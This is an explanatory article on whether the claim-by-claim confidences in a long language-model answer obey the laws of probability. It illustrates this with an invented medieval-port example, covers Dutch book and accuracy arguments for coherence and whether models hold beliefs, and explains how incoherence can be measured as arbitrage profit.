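# Probabilistic coherence of the confidences within one long AI answer

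## Claims, confidence and the laws of probability

A group of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them, and incoherent otherwise. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of a dry day is incoherent, because the two chances must add up to 100%. Anyone can check this before knowing whether it rains.

The same question arises for long answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An answer of several paragraphs makes many claims, or statements that can each be true or false. Some of these claims imply others or rule them out. Researchers have found several ways to assign each claim a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that represents the model's probability that the claim is true. Probability theory limits which combinations of confidences are consistent, regardless of the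 facts. A reader may therefore be able to tell that the confidences are inconsistent without being able to check any of the claims.

### Splitting an answer and scoring the pieces

Most methods divide the answer into units, score each unit, and combine the scores into one for the whole answer. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) describe these three stages in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. The units are either sentences or single claims, which are usually extracted by a language model. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite an answer as self-contained claims of at most fifteen words, with every pronoun replaced by what it refers to. *TriQua* (2026) prompts the model to use the user's question as context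 and keep only statements that an outside fact-checker could in principle verify. A model may still return two claims as one, as in the example from *IUQ* (2026), "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", where the year could be right and the place wrong.

The simplest way to get a confidence is to ask for it. The model writes a number next to each claim, or gives one in reply to a follow-up question. A different method reads the probabilities inside the model. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a prompt shows the model a claim and asks for the single word True or False, the confidence is

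P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)),

as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, with both probabilities taken at the first position of the reply.

Sampling needs neither a stated number nor access to the model's insides. Researchers put the original question to the model several more times and see how many of the new answers support the claim. In one version from Bouchard and colleagues, the confidence in a claim s after m further answers y₁ to yₘ is

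c(s) = [η(y₁, s) + … + η(yₘ, s)] / m,

where η is a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly an answer supports s. If eight of ten answers fully support the claim and two do not support it at all, the confidence is 0.8. Hedges in the text can serve too: *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares the other signals with numbers that it assigns to the model's own hedging phrases.

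The choice of method for measuring a model's confidence affects the results. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put the same 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and kept 99 after checking the reference answers. A correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one in about 95% of pairs. When the researchers instead measured confidence by agreement with three further answers, the figure was below 80%, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three further answers matched the wrong one. Rephrasing the request for a confidence, with the answers held fixed, moved the stated numbers by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*,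 found much less stability in five small Qwen2.5 models, whose stated confidences barely correlated from one prompt template to the next. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), whether stated or token-based confidence looks better can depend on how researchers set up the comparison.

What nearly all this work has in common is that it scores claims one at a time. A good example is LoVEC, a training method from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, which teaches a model to put a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence as it writes. During training, a fact-checking model gives every sentence i a factuality score fᵢ, and the model's reward rises with the average over all sentences of

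fᵢ log cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) log(1 − cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This punishes confident errors severely, and it works: on one test set the gap between confidence and factuality fell from 15.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning to 2.5. But each term of the average contains one sentence's score and that same sentence's factuality. No term compares two scores. The model does make some use of its earlier scores, since hiding them raised the gap from 2.5 to 4.4 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that an earlier score serves as an anchor for the next one, which is some way short of a check that the two agree.

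Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, go down to single claims. Their model lists its claims with a confidence for each, drops those below a threshold and writes the answer from the rest. They define a claim as something a checker can verify independently, and their training corrects each confidence against the truth of its own claim. Abbasli and colleagues mix two signals,

confidence = α × (share of sampled answers containing the claim) + (1 − α) × (verification score),

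and then rescale the result on questions with known answers. Again every claim passes through alone. Their conclusion lists "hierarchical confidence over interdependent claims" among the open directions.

Work on agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, provides a partial exception. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) break the claim that an agent did its job into sub-claims that are together equivalent to it, such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". A model scores each of the lowest-level sub-claims in a separate call, and the product of the scores becomes the confidence in the parent claim. The confidence in the parent therefore never exceeds the confidence in any of its sub-claims, as the laws of probability require. However, the product is correct only if the sub-claims are independent given the record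 of what the agent did, and the procedure does not check the sub-claims' scores against each other.

### The laws, applied to one answer

Consider an invented answer on why a medieval port declined. It yields five claims:

| | Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The harbour silted up before 1380 | 0.80 |
| C2 | That silting was the main cause | 0.70 |
| C3 | Plague was the main cause | 0.40 |
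| C4 | Something else was the main cause | 0.20 |
| C5 | The harbour silted up before 1400 | 0.75 |

Suppose also that the decline had exactly one main cause. A reader going through the list line by line might well accept every number, since nothing in it looks absurd.

The laws that bear on it follow from three axioms. In the version for sentences that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives, no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). Since "A or not A" is a logical truth whose two halves exclude each other, the complement law follows at once:

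P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

A model that gives C1 0.80 has to give "the harbour did not silt up before 1380" 0.20.

The same reasoning covers any partition, a list of alternatives of which exactly one is true. The probabilities over a partition A₁ to Aₙ add up to 1:

P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) = 1.

C2, C3 and C4 are a partition, so their confidences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.30. This violation depends on the stipulation about the main cause. A historian who thinks that silting and plague could both be the main cause would see no violation, because the three claims would not exclude each other. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, warns that if a logical relation is entered wrongly, a sound test refutes the wrong thing.

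Implication gives an inequality. If A implies B, then B is true whenever A is, and perhaps in other cases too, so

P(B) ≥ P(A).

If the harbour silted up before 1380 (C1), it had also silted up before 1400 (C5), so C5 should have at least C1's confidence of 0.80. It has 0.75. C2 is about the same silting as C1 and therefore implies it, so that pair passes, with C2 at 0.70 and C1 at 0.80. The gap between C1 and C5 is only 0.05, about as much as a confidence moved when Meyer and colleagues reworded the question. If a researcher had asked for the two numbers separately, the violation might be noise. The excess of 0.30 over the partition is harder to attribute to wording.

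The probabilities of A and of B do not fix the probability of "A and B", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) notes, but they do confine it:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper bound follows from the implication rule, because "A and B" implies each of its parts. Patrick Suppes proved in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (1 minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Applying this theorem to the argument with premises A and B and conclusion "A and B" gives the lower bound.

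These bounds also apply to claims that the answer never makes, such as "the harbour silted up before 1380, but plague was the main cause". From C1 and C3, the probability of this claim must be at least 0.80 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.20. But C2 accounts for 0.70 of the 0.80 in C1, and in those cases plague was not the main cause, so the probability can be at most 0.10, which contradicts the lower bound.

Words like "probably" follow the same rules. "Probably A and B" implies "probably A", but "probably A" and "probably B" together do not imply "probably A and B". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on such inferences. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct or on questions where "no" was correct, whichever was lower, so a model that always answered "yes" would score zero.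 Nine models did better than chance. Most of the 29 had openly available weights, so the result is weaker evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

The law of total probability needs one more notion, the conditional probability P(A | B), which is the probability of A given that B is true and equals P(A and B) / P(B). Splitting A into the part where B holds and the part where it does not gives

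P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not B) P(not B).

Here A is C1 and B is C2. If silting before 1380 was the main cause of the port's ruin, it must have happened, so P(C1 | C2) = 1 and 0.80 = 0.70 + 0.30 × P(C1 | not C2), which gives P(C1 | not C2) = 1/3. The model's confidences of 0.80 and 0.70 therefore imply a one-in-three chance that the harbour silted up before 1380 if this was not the main cause of the port's ruin. If the model gave 0.6 when asked for that probability, the three numbers would be incoherent, even though any two of them would be coherent together.

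Checking the laws one by one can miss a conflict that appears only when many claims are combined. The complete test starts with a list of every possible world, meaning every combination of true and false that logic allows. For the port, the silting came before 1380, between 1380 and 1400, or later if at all, and the main cause was the early silting, plague or something else. Two of these nine combinations are impossible, because the early silting cannot have been the main cause if it never happened. The remaining seven worlds can be given any weights that add up to 1, and the confidence in each claim is then the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. The coherent set contains every assignment of confidences that can be produced this way, and the five numbers in the table lie outside it.

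Whether the confidences pass a coherence check can depend on how the answer was split into claims. If the splitter had missed C3 and C5, the remaining confidences of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.20 would be coherent, with 0.10 left over for plague. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make against the stated confidences. It points out that adding claims to a set can raise this measure or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Finding no incoherence in a short list of claims is therefore only weak evidence that the whole answer is coherent.

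### Calibration, accuracy and logical consistency

Confidences are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims given 0.8 are true. Calibrated confidences can still be incoherent, as an example from Kato shows, adapted here to harbours. Of 200 ports, 100 silted up. A model gives "this harbour silted up" a confidence of 1 for those 100 and 0 for the others, and it gives "this harbour did not silt up" 0.5 every time. All the claims at 1 are true, all those at 0 are false, and half of those at 0.5 are true, so calibration is perfect. Yet the two confidences for each port add up to 1.5 or 0.5, when coherence requires them to add up to 1.

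Kato proves that if the confidences for each type of claim are calibrated, their averages over many cases must be coherent. In the example, the average sum is 1. One answer in which C1 exceeds C5 therefore does not prove that a model is miscalibrated, but a model that gives the earlier date the higher confidence on average, over many ports, cannot be calibrated on both types of claim. The documentation of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for yes-or-no questions, called it calibrated while showing a question and its negation whose probabilities summed to 1.19. As Kato observes, that sum need not contradict the claim of calibration.

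Coherence does not guarantee accuracy either. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is coherent but hopeless. A model could likewise give plague a confidence of 1 and the other four claims about the port a confidence of 0. These confidences obey the laws of probability, since they fit a possible world in which the harbour never silted up. If early silting was the main cause, the model is as wrong as it can be on four of the five claims. A coherence test cannot detect this error because it uses only the confidences and the logical relations between the claims. Passing the test also does not show that the model holds coherent beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar attribute coherence to the responses, which may or may not reflect anything that deserves to be called belief.

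Assertions are logically consistent if they could all be true together, regardless of how confident the model is in each. Suppose the answer about the port asserts only what the model rates above 0.5. It then states that the harbour silted up before 1380, that it had therefore silted up before 1400, and that the silting was the main cause of the decline. These claims could all be true, so the answer is consistent. But the model's confidences of 0.80 for the earlier date and 0.75 for the later one are incoherent, because silting before 1380 implies silting before 1400 and so cannot be more probable.

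## Why confidences should be coherent, and the objections

The confidences about the port break the laws of probability. This is a fault only if confidences ought to obey those laws, a requirement that philosophers call probabilism. Its defenders rely mainly on the Dutch book argument, which concerns the money that someone could lose by betting at incoherent prices, and the accuracy argument, which concerns how far incoherent confidences lie from the truth. Both arguments were designed for human believers, so their premises need to be re-examined when the confidences come from a language model.

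### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey mentioned the argument in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926), and Bruno de Finetti developed the link between belief and betting in 1937. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives, the premises are roughly these:

1. A confidence of q in a claim makes q dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Whoever holds the confidence should be willing to buy or sell at that price.
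2. If a set of prices breaks the laws of probability, a bookmaker can choose tickets at those prices that lose money for the other side whatever turns out to be true.
3. Confidences that expose their holder to a sure loss are defective.

Therefore confidences ought to obey the laws of probability.

The three explanations of the port's decline have confidences of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. Someone who treats these as prices for tickets that each pay $1 if the explanation is true will pay $1.30 for all three. Exactly one explanation is true, so the buyer gets back $1.00 and always loses 30 cents. If the confidences added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could profit by buying the tickets instead of selling them. The confidences for the two dates also allow a sure loss. The victim buys a ticket on silting before 1380 for 80 cents and sells one on silting before 1400 for 75 cents, which loses 5 cents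 at the outset. If the harbour silted up between the two dates, the victim also owes a dollar on the ticket sold and receives nothing on the ticket bought, so the total loss is $1.05. Otherwise, the two tickets pay the same amount and the loss stays at 5 cents.

Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955 that if prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The betting argument for coherence depends on this result, because it would give no reason to prefer coherent prices if they were open to the same attack as incoherent ones.

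Critics have mostly attacked the link between confidence and betting. A person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The fair price of several bets together may also differ from the sum of their separate fair prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. This person might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both, since losing both would mean walking home. Alan Hájek also noted that if a set of bets guarantees a loss, taking the other side of those bets guarantees a gain, so the same reasoning could be used to argue that people ought to be incoherent. He answers this by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent bettors can then make sure gains too, but only incoherent ones are open to sure losses.

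Although a language model places no bets and has no money to lose, the argument still matters because users act on the model's numbers. Andrews and Sarkar point out that people increasingly use language models to support life decisions and may trust that the forecasts come from one coherent picture of the world. Nobody could trade on the forecasts in their tests, so the guaranteed profit they report is only a measure of incoherence.

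Incoherence can make a decision arbitrary even without a bookmaker. Suppose an archaeologist will pay for a dig if there is at least a 78% chance that the harbour silted up before 1400. The model's answer gives that claim a confidence of 0.75, but it also gives 0.80 to silting before 1380, which implies at least 0.80 for silting before 1400. Whether the archaeologist pays for the dig then depends on which part of the answer they read.

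Ramsey saw the fault in much the same way. He wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, that person's choices would depend "on the precise form in which the options were offered". On this reading, which Brian Skyrms later defended, the lost money only illustrates an inconsistency in how a person values the same thing under two descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the inconsistency then lies in the beliefs together with how the person uses them to value options. A model's answer contains only the numbers, and it is the archaeologist who uses them to value options.

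The reply about users therefore works, but it makes coherence a practical matter. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected in 1979 that losing money has no bearing on whether the beliefs are true. A historian who wants to know what happened to the port, with no practical stake in the answer, could fairly ask why the numbers should be coherent.

### The accuracy argument

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, accepts this objection and replaces money with closeness to the truth. A confidence, on this view, is an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Estimates differ from guesses in that closeness counts. If a batter gets five hits, an estimate of three was better than an estimate of two, although both were wrong. The argument then has four premises:

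1. What makes a set of confidences bad, as a representation of the world, is its inaccuracy.
2. A suitable penalty measures that inaccuracy, such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the confidences and the truth values.
3. It is irrational to hold one set of confidences if another has a lower penalty in every possible case.
4. For every incoherent set of confidences, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible case.

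The last premise is a theorem, and the two dates show how it works. Moving the model's 0.80 and 0.75 to their midpoint, 0.775, makes the pair coherent and lowers the Brier penalty in all three possible cases:

| When the harbour silted up | Penalty for 0.80 and 0.75 | Penalty for 0.775 and 0.775 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1380 | 0.1025 | 0.10125 |
| Between 1380 and 1400 | 0.7025 | 0.65125 |
| Later or never | 1.2025 | 1.20125 |

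A graph shows why, with confidence in the earlier date on the horizontal axis and confidence in the later date on the vertical axis. The three possible cases are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent pairs fill the triangle between them. The model's pair, (0.80, 0.75), lies just outside one edge, and the nearest point on that edge is (0.775, 0.775). The whole triangle lies on the far side of that edge, so moving the pair straight to the nearest point brings it closer to all three corners. De Finetti proved that this holds for any number of claims, because the coherent set is always a convex body with the possible cases at its corners.

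De Finetti's proof concerned a game in which a player names a number for each claim and then pays a penalty in money. Any penalty would do, since a player who loves money will try to reduce it. Joyce needs a penalty that measures inaccuracy, because otherwise nobody who cares about the truth would have a reason to reduce it.

Whether coherent confidences do better depends on the choice of penalty. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and truth value, not its square, and exactly one of three explanations is true. A confidence of 1/3 in each is coherent, and its total penalty is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever explanation is true. A confidence of 0 in each is incoherent, since one of them must be true, yet its total penalty is 1, which is lower than the coherent set's in every possible case.

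Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, show which penalties avoid this. A scoring rule gives a confidence x the penalty s(1, x) if the claim is true and s(0, x) if it is false. The rule is proper if it is continuous and if, for every p between 0 and 1, the expected penalty

p × s(1, x) + (1 − p) × s(0, x)

is lowest when x = p and nowhere else. A forecaster who really holds p then does best, by the forecaster's own lights, to report p. Squared distance passes this test. Someone with a confidence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. With plain distance the expected penalties are 0.48 and 0.47, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Predd and colleagues prove that for every proper rule, some coherent set beats any given incoherent set in all possible cases, and that no other set does at least as well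 as a coherent one in all of them. Their proof assumes that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for single claims. Later work removed that assumption, and Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that no weaker one would do.

Properness itself may not be a fair requirement, because the formula weighs the claim by p and its negation by 1 − p, which already assumes the complement law. Joyce makes a similar complaint about an earlier argument by Roger Rosenkrantz, since expected accuracy only makes sense for someone whose beliefs already obey the laws of probability. Joyce therefore places conditions on the penalty directly. Patrick Maher found one of these conditions considerably stronger than Joyce had supposed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's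 *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011).

The circularity matters less when people score a model from outside, because they have their own reasons not to reward exaggeration, and many already use proper scoring rules. LoVEC, which trains a model to put a confidence after each sentence, uses one such rule, a logarithmic score, as its reward. The theorem applies to this reward when each sentence is either true or false. Apart from the effects of rounding, for any incoherent set of confidences, some coherent set would get a higher reward whichever sentences are true, even though no term of the reward compares two sentences.

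Some philosophers proposed distance from calibration as the measure instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Joyce rejects it. Suppose a coin lands heads on the first of 1,000 tosses and tails on all the others. A confidence of 0.001 in "heads on the first toss" is then perfectly calibrated, because one in 1,000 such claims is true. This measure penalizes a confidence of 0.993, although the claim is true and 0.993 is much closer to 1. Defenders of calibration can reply that confidences should match frequencies rather than the truth of single claims, but someone reading an answer about one port wants to know about that port.

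The claim that inaccuracy is the only fault is also open to question. Perhaps a confidence should fit the evidence too, and that demand can conflict with the demand for accuracy. Suppose the surviving records support exactly 0.80 for silting before 1380. Under the Brier score, every coherent pair that scores better than the model's pair in all three cases gives the earlier date less than 0.776, which is lower than the evidence supports. The best reply is that evidence supporting 0.80 for the earlier date supports at least 0.80 for the later one, so the mistake is in the 0.75, and the historian should raise it. The theorem shows that something is wrong with the pair, but not which number is wrong or how to correct it.

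A coherent set of confidences can also be less accurate than an incoherent one. If early silting was the main cause, the coherent answer that is certain of plague has a Brier penalty of 4, compared with about 0.39 for the model's five incoherent confidences.

### Reasoners who cannot see every consequence

Both arguments cover every case that logic allows, and assume that someone knows which cases those are. The resulting standard is demanding, because anyone who obeys the laws of probability must be certain of every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. If necessary truths count as well, someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and gives it a confidence of 0.9, is incoherent, even though 0.9 may be exactly what their evidence supports. Someone who knows only that a formula is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood might reasonably give it 0.5, but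 probabilism forbids that too.

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking proposed to remedy this by counting as possible whatever a person has not yet ruled out. The person's probabilities then must fit what the person knows, but not everything that follows from it, so the person with 0.9 confidence in Fermat's theorem is no longer incoherent. This does much less to excuse the answer about the port, because nobody needs a long proof to see that a date before 1380 is also before 1400. The objection is stronger for an answer with a hundred claims, where a conflict may appear only when someone combines dozens of them.

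*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a standard that a computer program can meet. The program sets prices for mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. Its prices meet the standard if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits against them over time. Andrews (2026) applies de Finetti's theorem to language models in *Revealed Rationality* and describes this standard as a related no-arbitrage principle in a different setting. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices become coherent in the limit, though they may be incoherent at any given moment. The result therefore allows a bounded reasoner some incoherence, but it doesn't set a limit for a single answer.

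Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that removing part of the incoherence is worthwhile even if full coherence is out of reach. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), by Glauber De Bona and Staffel, shows mathematically that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. In the example of the two dates, moving each confidence halfway to their midpoint gives 0.7875 and 0.7625. These still break the implication rule, but the Brier penalty falls in all three cases. If the harbour silted up between the dates, for instance, the penalty falls from 0.7025 to 0.6766.

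The direction of the change matters, however. Raising only the later date's confidence, to 0.80, removes the incoherence, but if the harbour never silted up, the penalty rises from 1.2025 to 1.28. A historian with good evidence for the 0.80 should accept that risk. Someone who knows only that the two numbers conflict has no reason to accept it, and only a move towards the coherent set in a suitable direction guarantees a lower penalty.

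### Whether a language model has degrees of belief

Philosophers wrote about people's degrees of belief, and it is unclear whether language models have any. In *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that researchers who attribute a confidence to a model generally mean it literally, as a description of a state of the model. They find it plausible that such states exist but regard the evidence as inconclusive. They also warn that even if models have degrees of belief, the usual measurements may not detect them, which would make most published attributions false. The trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues illustrates this problem, because stated confidences separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement between repeated answers did. The two methods are therefore very unlikely to have measured the same degree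 of belief.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set four conditions that a representation inside a model should meet to count as belief-like. It should be accurate, be coherent across related claims, work in the same way across different subjects, and be used by the model in producing its behaviour. Incoherent confidences may therefore mean that the model's beliefs are badly organised, or that the numbers do not measure beliefs at all.

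In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (February 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested the condition about use experimentally. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked in one session for the probability that the patient had a certain medical condition. In a separate session, they asked the model to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on 200 cases per task with five repetitions. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

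The researchers did not know how heavily each model weighted a missed diagnosis or a false alarm, so they looked for patterns that no rational decision-maker could show under any weighting. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about whether a patient is ill, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model should diagnose illness equally often in the sick and the healthy. If it diagnoses the sick ones more often, its decisions use information that the stated probability leaves out.

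All 16 combinations of model and task showed such a connection, but its size varied greatly. Knowing the patient's true condition improved predictions of DeepSeek's decisions on fever by 23%, but improved predictions of GPT-5's decisions on diabetes, with high reasoning, by only about 0.2%. Some of the connection might have come from other details in the patient's description that affected the decision directly. When Yamin and colleagues accounted for those details, a significant improvement remained in 12 of the 16 combinations.

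In other results, the stated probabilities behaved more like beliefs. A higher stated probability should make a model more inclined to diagnose the condition than to rule it out, and this pattern reversed significantly only for Llama on diabetes. GPT-5 with high reasoning showed no reversals even in choices that involved deferring. The researchers also told the models that a particular scoring rule would apply to their probabilities, which should not change what a model believes. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the probabilities changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the question. Llama's changed by about 0.22 on average, more than twice as much as under repetition.

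Another test measured only coherence. The researchers asked for the probability of the condition, then for its probability within each of several groups of patients, and for the probability that the patient belonged to each group. By the law of total probability, the first number should equal the average of the group probabilities, weighted by the probability of belonging to each group. The models usually missed this average by much more than a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the decision tests were not reliably more coherent. A number can therefore meet one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions by guiding a model's decisions reasonably well, yet fail another because it is incoherent with the model's other numbers. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are not fully consistent with rational choice, but that for many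 models and tasks the departure is mild. Their tests can refute the claim that a number is the model's belief but cannot confirm it, since even a model that acted at random and stated random probabilities would pass the test of who is really ill.

### Judging the text alone

If models have no beliefs, nobody can call an incoherent model irrational, and the premises about what a believer should pay for a ticket, or should aim at, don't apply. The theorems still hold, because they are about lists of numbers. A user who treated incoherent confidences as fair prices could suffer a sure loss, and for any proper score, some coherent list would have been closer to the truth in every possible case. These are defects in a text that gives probabilities, just as a contradiction is a defect in a text that states facts.

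Confidences have to be coherent only if they are offered as probabilities and from a single standpoint. A confidence obtained by sampling measures how often the model's answers mention a claim. Such frequencies can break the laws of probability without any mistake, since an answer may mention two rival explanations or none. They are faulty only when someone presents them as the probabilities that the claims are true. Andrews adds that a model playing a weather forecaster in one session and something else in another need not give consistent confidences across the two, and recommends testing coherence within one fixed role. Confidences in a single answer normally meet both conditions. A reader who finds 0.80 for silting before 1380 and 0.75 for silting before 1400 in the same answer can therefore object to the pair without deciding whether the model believes anything.

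## Measuring and repairing incoherence

In the answer about the port, the confidences for the dates and for the causes both break the laws of probability, but not equally badly. One measure for comparing such conflicts is the arbitrage profit, the most that a bettor could be sure of winning per dollar staked at odds set by the model's confidences. Making the confidences coherent requires changing at least one of them by this same amount, and none needs to change by more. The arbitrage profit doesn't determine which repair to make, so researchers use projection, which replaces the confidences with the nearest coherent ones.

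### The largest sure gain

The calculation starts from the seven possible cases. In this table, 1 means the claim is true in that case and 0 means it is false.

| Harbour silted up | Main cause | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1380 | Early silting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Before 1380 | Plague | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Before 1380 | Something else | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
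| 1380 to 1400 | Plague | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1380 to 1400 | Something else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Later or never | Plague | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Later or never | Something else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Model's confidence* | | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

As in the Dutch book argument, each confidence is the price of a $1 ticket. Let pᵢ be the price for claim i, and let Mᵢⱼ be the 1 or 0 for claim i in case j. Let bᵢ be the number of tickets that a bettor buys on claim i, which may be a fraction, and is negative if the bettor sells. In case j the bettor gains

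b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ).

Andrews and Sarkar define the arbitrage profit as the largest gain that bets b₁, …, bₙ can guarantee when |b₁| + … + |bₙ| is at most 1.

Without a limit on the size of bets, a bettor with a sure gain of one cent could turn it into a million dollars by betting more, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a test of how well language models update on evidence, records only whether a sure gain exists. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) divide the sure loss by the amount invested in the bets, which differs between buyer and seller. If one ticket is sold on each of the three causes, the buyer's possible losses are 70, 40 and 20 cents, which add up to $1.30, and the seller's are 30, 60 and 80 cents, which add up to $1.70. The seller's sure gain of 30 cents is 23% of the buyer's total and 18% of the seller's. Andrews and Sarkar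 count every ticket as a $1 stake whatever its price, so the total stake is $3 and the gain is 10%. Profits from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

A linear program finds the best bets by maximizing a linear quantity, t, under linear constraints. Each of the seven cases adds the constraint that the bettor's gain must be at least t. The limit on stakes contains absolute values, which are not linear, but counting tickets bought and tickets sold separately removes them. Standard software solves a problem of this size instantly.

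In the port example, the bettor does best by selling a third of a ticket on each of C2, C3 and C4. The bettor takes in 1.30/3 and pays out 1.00/3, so the gain is 0.10 in every case. Betting on the dates, by selling half a ticket on C1 and buying half a ticket on C5, guarantees only 0.025. Moving part of the stake from the causes to the dates would reduce the sure gain, so the arbitrage profit is 0.10.

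The solution also shows where the conflict is, because the bettor trades only on the claims involved. In one example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave probabilities for fourteen events about a share's return the next day. It gave 0.4000 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The bettor's best strategy was to buy a third of a ticket on each range, sell a third of a ticket on the combined range, and place no bets on the other eleven events. This guaranteed a gain of 0.0111.

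### Why the gain equals a distance

The bets above guarantee a profit of at least 0.10. To prove that no other bets guarantee more, we can look for a coherent set of confidences close enough to the model's. Suppose a coherent set differs from the model's confidences by at most d on every claim. Because the set is coherent, some weights on the seven cases produce it. If we use those weights to average the bettor's gain over the cases, each ticket contributes the difference between its coherent confidence and its price, which is at most d. With a total stake of 1, the average gain is then at most d. The worst-case gain cannot exceed the average, so the sure gain is also at most d.

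The confidences 0.775, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.775 for C1 to C5 are such a set. They come from weights of 0.60 on early silting as the main cause, 0.175 on plague with silting before 1380, 0.125 on plague with no silting by 1400, and 0.10 on another cause with no silting by 1400. Each is within 0.10 of the original confidence, so no bets can guarantee more than 0.10. Anyone can check both halves of this argument by hand instead of relying on the software.

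The two halves always meet in this way. Imagine a game in which the bettor chooses the bets and an opponent chooses the weights on the cases. If rᵢ is the total weight of the cases in which claim i is true, the bettor's average gain is

b₁(r₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(rₙ − pₙ).

If the bettor moves first, the opponent puts all the weight on the bettor's worst case, and the result is the arbitrage profit. If the opponent moves first, the bettor stakes everything on the claim with the largest difference between rᵢ and pᵢ. The opponent's best choice is then the coherent set that makes this largest difference as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, the order of the moves does not affect the result in a game of this kind, so

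arbitrage profit = min over coherent r of max over claims i of |rᵢ − pᵢ|.

Mathematicians call this pairing of a maximum with a minimum "duality". De Bona and Finger (2015) showed in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* that measures of incoherence based on Dutch books coincide with measures based on distance. Andrews and Sarkar give the short proof, as does Dragonevskiy (2026) in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*.

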